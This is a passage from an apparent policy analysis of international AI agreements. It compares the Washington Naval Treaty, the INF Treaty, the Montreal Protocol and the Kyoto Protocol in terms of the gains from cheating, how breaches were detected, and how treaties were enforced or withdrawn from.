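The four treaties below restricted different things and had different outcomes. Breaking any of them would not have given a country an advantage comparable to a decisive lead in AI. A country that broke one could gain an edge, save money or sell a banned product, but its rivals could still respond.

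### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also stopped nearly all construction of such ships for ten years.

A country that broke the limits could have gained an advantage at sea, though not quickly. A battleship took years to build, in a yard that thousands of people could see. The treaty provided no inspectors and only required governments to tell each other when they began a new ship and how large it would be, but naval attachés could check much of this for themselves. A rival with large shipyards had time to respond before the new ship was ready.

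This worked better for the number of battleships than for the size of smaller ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could build, so the navies competed in building cruisers instead. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit, and outsiders could not easily measure a ship's weight. The parties present at London in 1930 dealt with part of the problem by agreeing on new limits, including limits on total cruiser tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan.

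Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers had read its negotiators' instructions and knew how far it would compromise. Japan accepted 60 per cent. In return, the treaty barred new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including at American bases in the Philippines and Guam, which made a smaller Japanese fleet more effective close to home. This concession resembles the payments that allow unequal countries to comply in the models.

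Japan's navy resented the ratio, and by 1934 the government was demanding equality with Britain and the United States, which refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000 tons.

The main limits therefore lasted about 14 years and ended through open withdrawal rather than secret cheating. The agreement no longer appealed to Japan, which wanted a larger role in Asia and whose armed forces had gained influence at home. This fits the idea of a time-consistent agreement better than a simple repeated game, in which nothing changes, because a payment that is enough in the first year may not be enough in the twelfth. The notice period gave the other navies some time to prepare, but two years'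 notice in an AI agreement would help only if the country leaving kept to the limits until the notice ran out.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The ban applied equally to both countries, but the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States (1,846 compared with 846).

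Inspectors watched the missiles' destruction, visited declared sites and monitored one factory gate in each country. Their right to inspect ended on schedule in 2001, and monitoring then depended on satellites and other national intelligence.

According to the American government, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied it and said American missile-defence launchers violated the treaty. The United States tried diplomacy and sanctions, then suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left that August. The treaty had lasted 31 years, though by the American account Russia had been breaking it for at least the last decade.

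The gain from cheating was modest. Both countries already had long-range nuclear weapons and could place similar missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. Land-based missiles were cheaper to operate and easier to hide. The response was correspondingly slow. By the earlier calculation of tolerable delays, a response that took about a decade could have deterred a patient government that expected the contest to last, but not one that saw a 10 per cent chance each year that the contest would end.

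This history gives some support to the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that Washington is slow to confront violations. The inspections had already ended, so it does not show that inspection failed. Even if they had continued, inspectors at declared sites might have missed a new missile made elsewhere. China also affected the American decision to leave. It was not a party and had built many missiles of the banned type, so the United States had less to lose by ending the agreement. Limits on American and Chinese AI could come under similar pressure if another country caught up.

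### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments adopted it in September 1987, and it has been in force since January 1989. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and its parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

Cheating offered little to a government. Companies could save money by using the old chemicals in refrigerators and foam, and smugglers could sell them, but substitutes soon became available. The harm from a thinner ozone layer was large, and cutting emissions protected a country's own citizens. An American government analysis in the late 1980s estimated that if the United States cut its emissions, even if no other country did, it would gain about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. A country with those payoffs was better off cutting emissions whatever others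 did, so the treaty is a weak test of whether countries can resist the temptation to cheat.

Poorer countries had less reason to join, so the parties gave them ten more years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund that richer countries paid for. The fund made payments over time as countries complied, rather than all at once. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Members could carry out this threat at little cost because it protected their own industries.

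Atmospheric measurements revealed the largest known breach. In 2018, American government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year. Researchers using measurements from South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

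Other countries put pressure on the government where the breach occurred, and that government had reason to enforce its own law. They did not retaliate by making the chemical again, which would have hurt them too. A similar response might suit a case where a private company hides an AI training run from its government. But a trained model, unlike CFC-11, leaves no trace that scientists in other countries can measure without entering the site. The CFC-11 breach also went undetected for about six years. That delay was short enough for the ozone layer, but inspectors in Gan's example would have only months.

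### The Kyoto Protocol

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and it came into force in 2005. The protocol gave only 37 countries binding targets, which required them to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 5 per cent from their 1990 levels (Harstad, 2020, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*). Developing countries had none. During the negotiations, the United States accepted a 7 per cent cut, which was more than it had wanted, and it never ratified the agreement.

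A country that ignored its target could keep using cheap fossil fuels while benefiting from other countries' cuts. Violations were fairly easy to detect, because governments reported their emissions every year and expert teams reviewed the figures. Enforcement was weaker. A country that missed its target for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty, but it could avoid this by leaving the treaty or refusing a target for that period.

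Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in December 2012, when its emissions were far above its target. The countries that stayed in all met their targets for the first period, though nine did so only by using credits or allowances from elsewhere. Much of this compliance may have taken little effort, because emissions in Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries had collapsed with their economies in the 1990s, before the treaty took effect, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions in other countries.

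The Kyoto Protocol failed mainly because of weak participation. The largest emitters were outside it or had no targets, and seven of the original signatories declined to contribute to a second period. Two AI powers would have less chance to free-ride in this way.

Governments responded with the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which nearly every country sets its own target and the targets are not legally binding. Harstad argues that Kyoto needed legal force because its deeper cuts created a stronger temptation to defect, while countries can keep their shallower Paris promises with less outside pressure. The change may have been sensible for a problem to which nearly 200 countries contribute. Two AI powers that each chose their own limits would probably also keep them, but those limits might barely slow either of them down.
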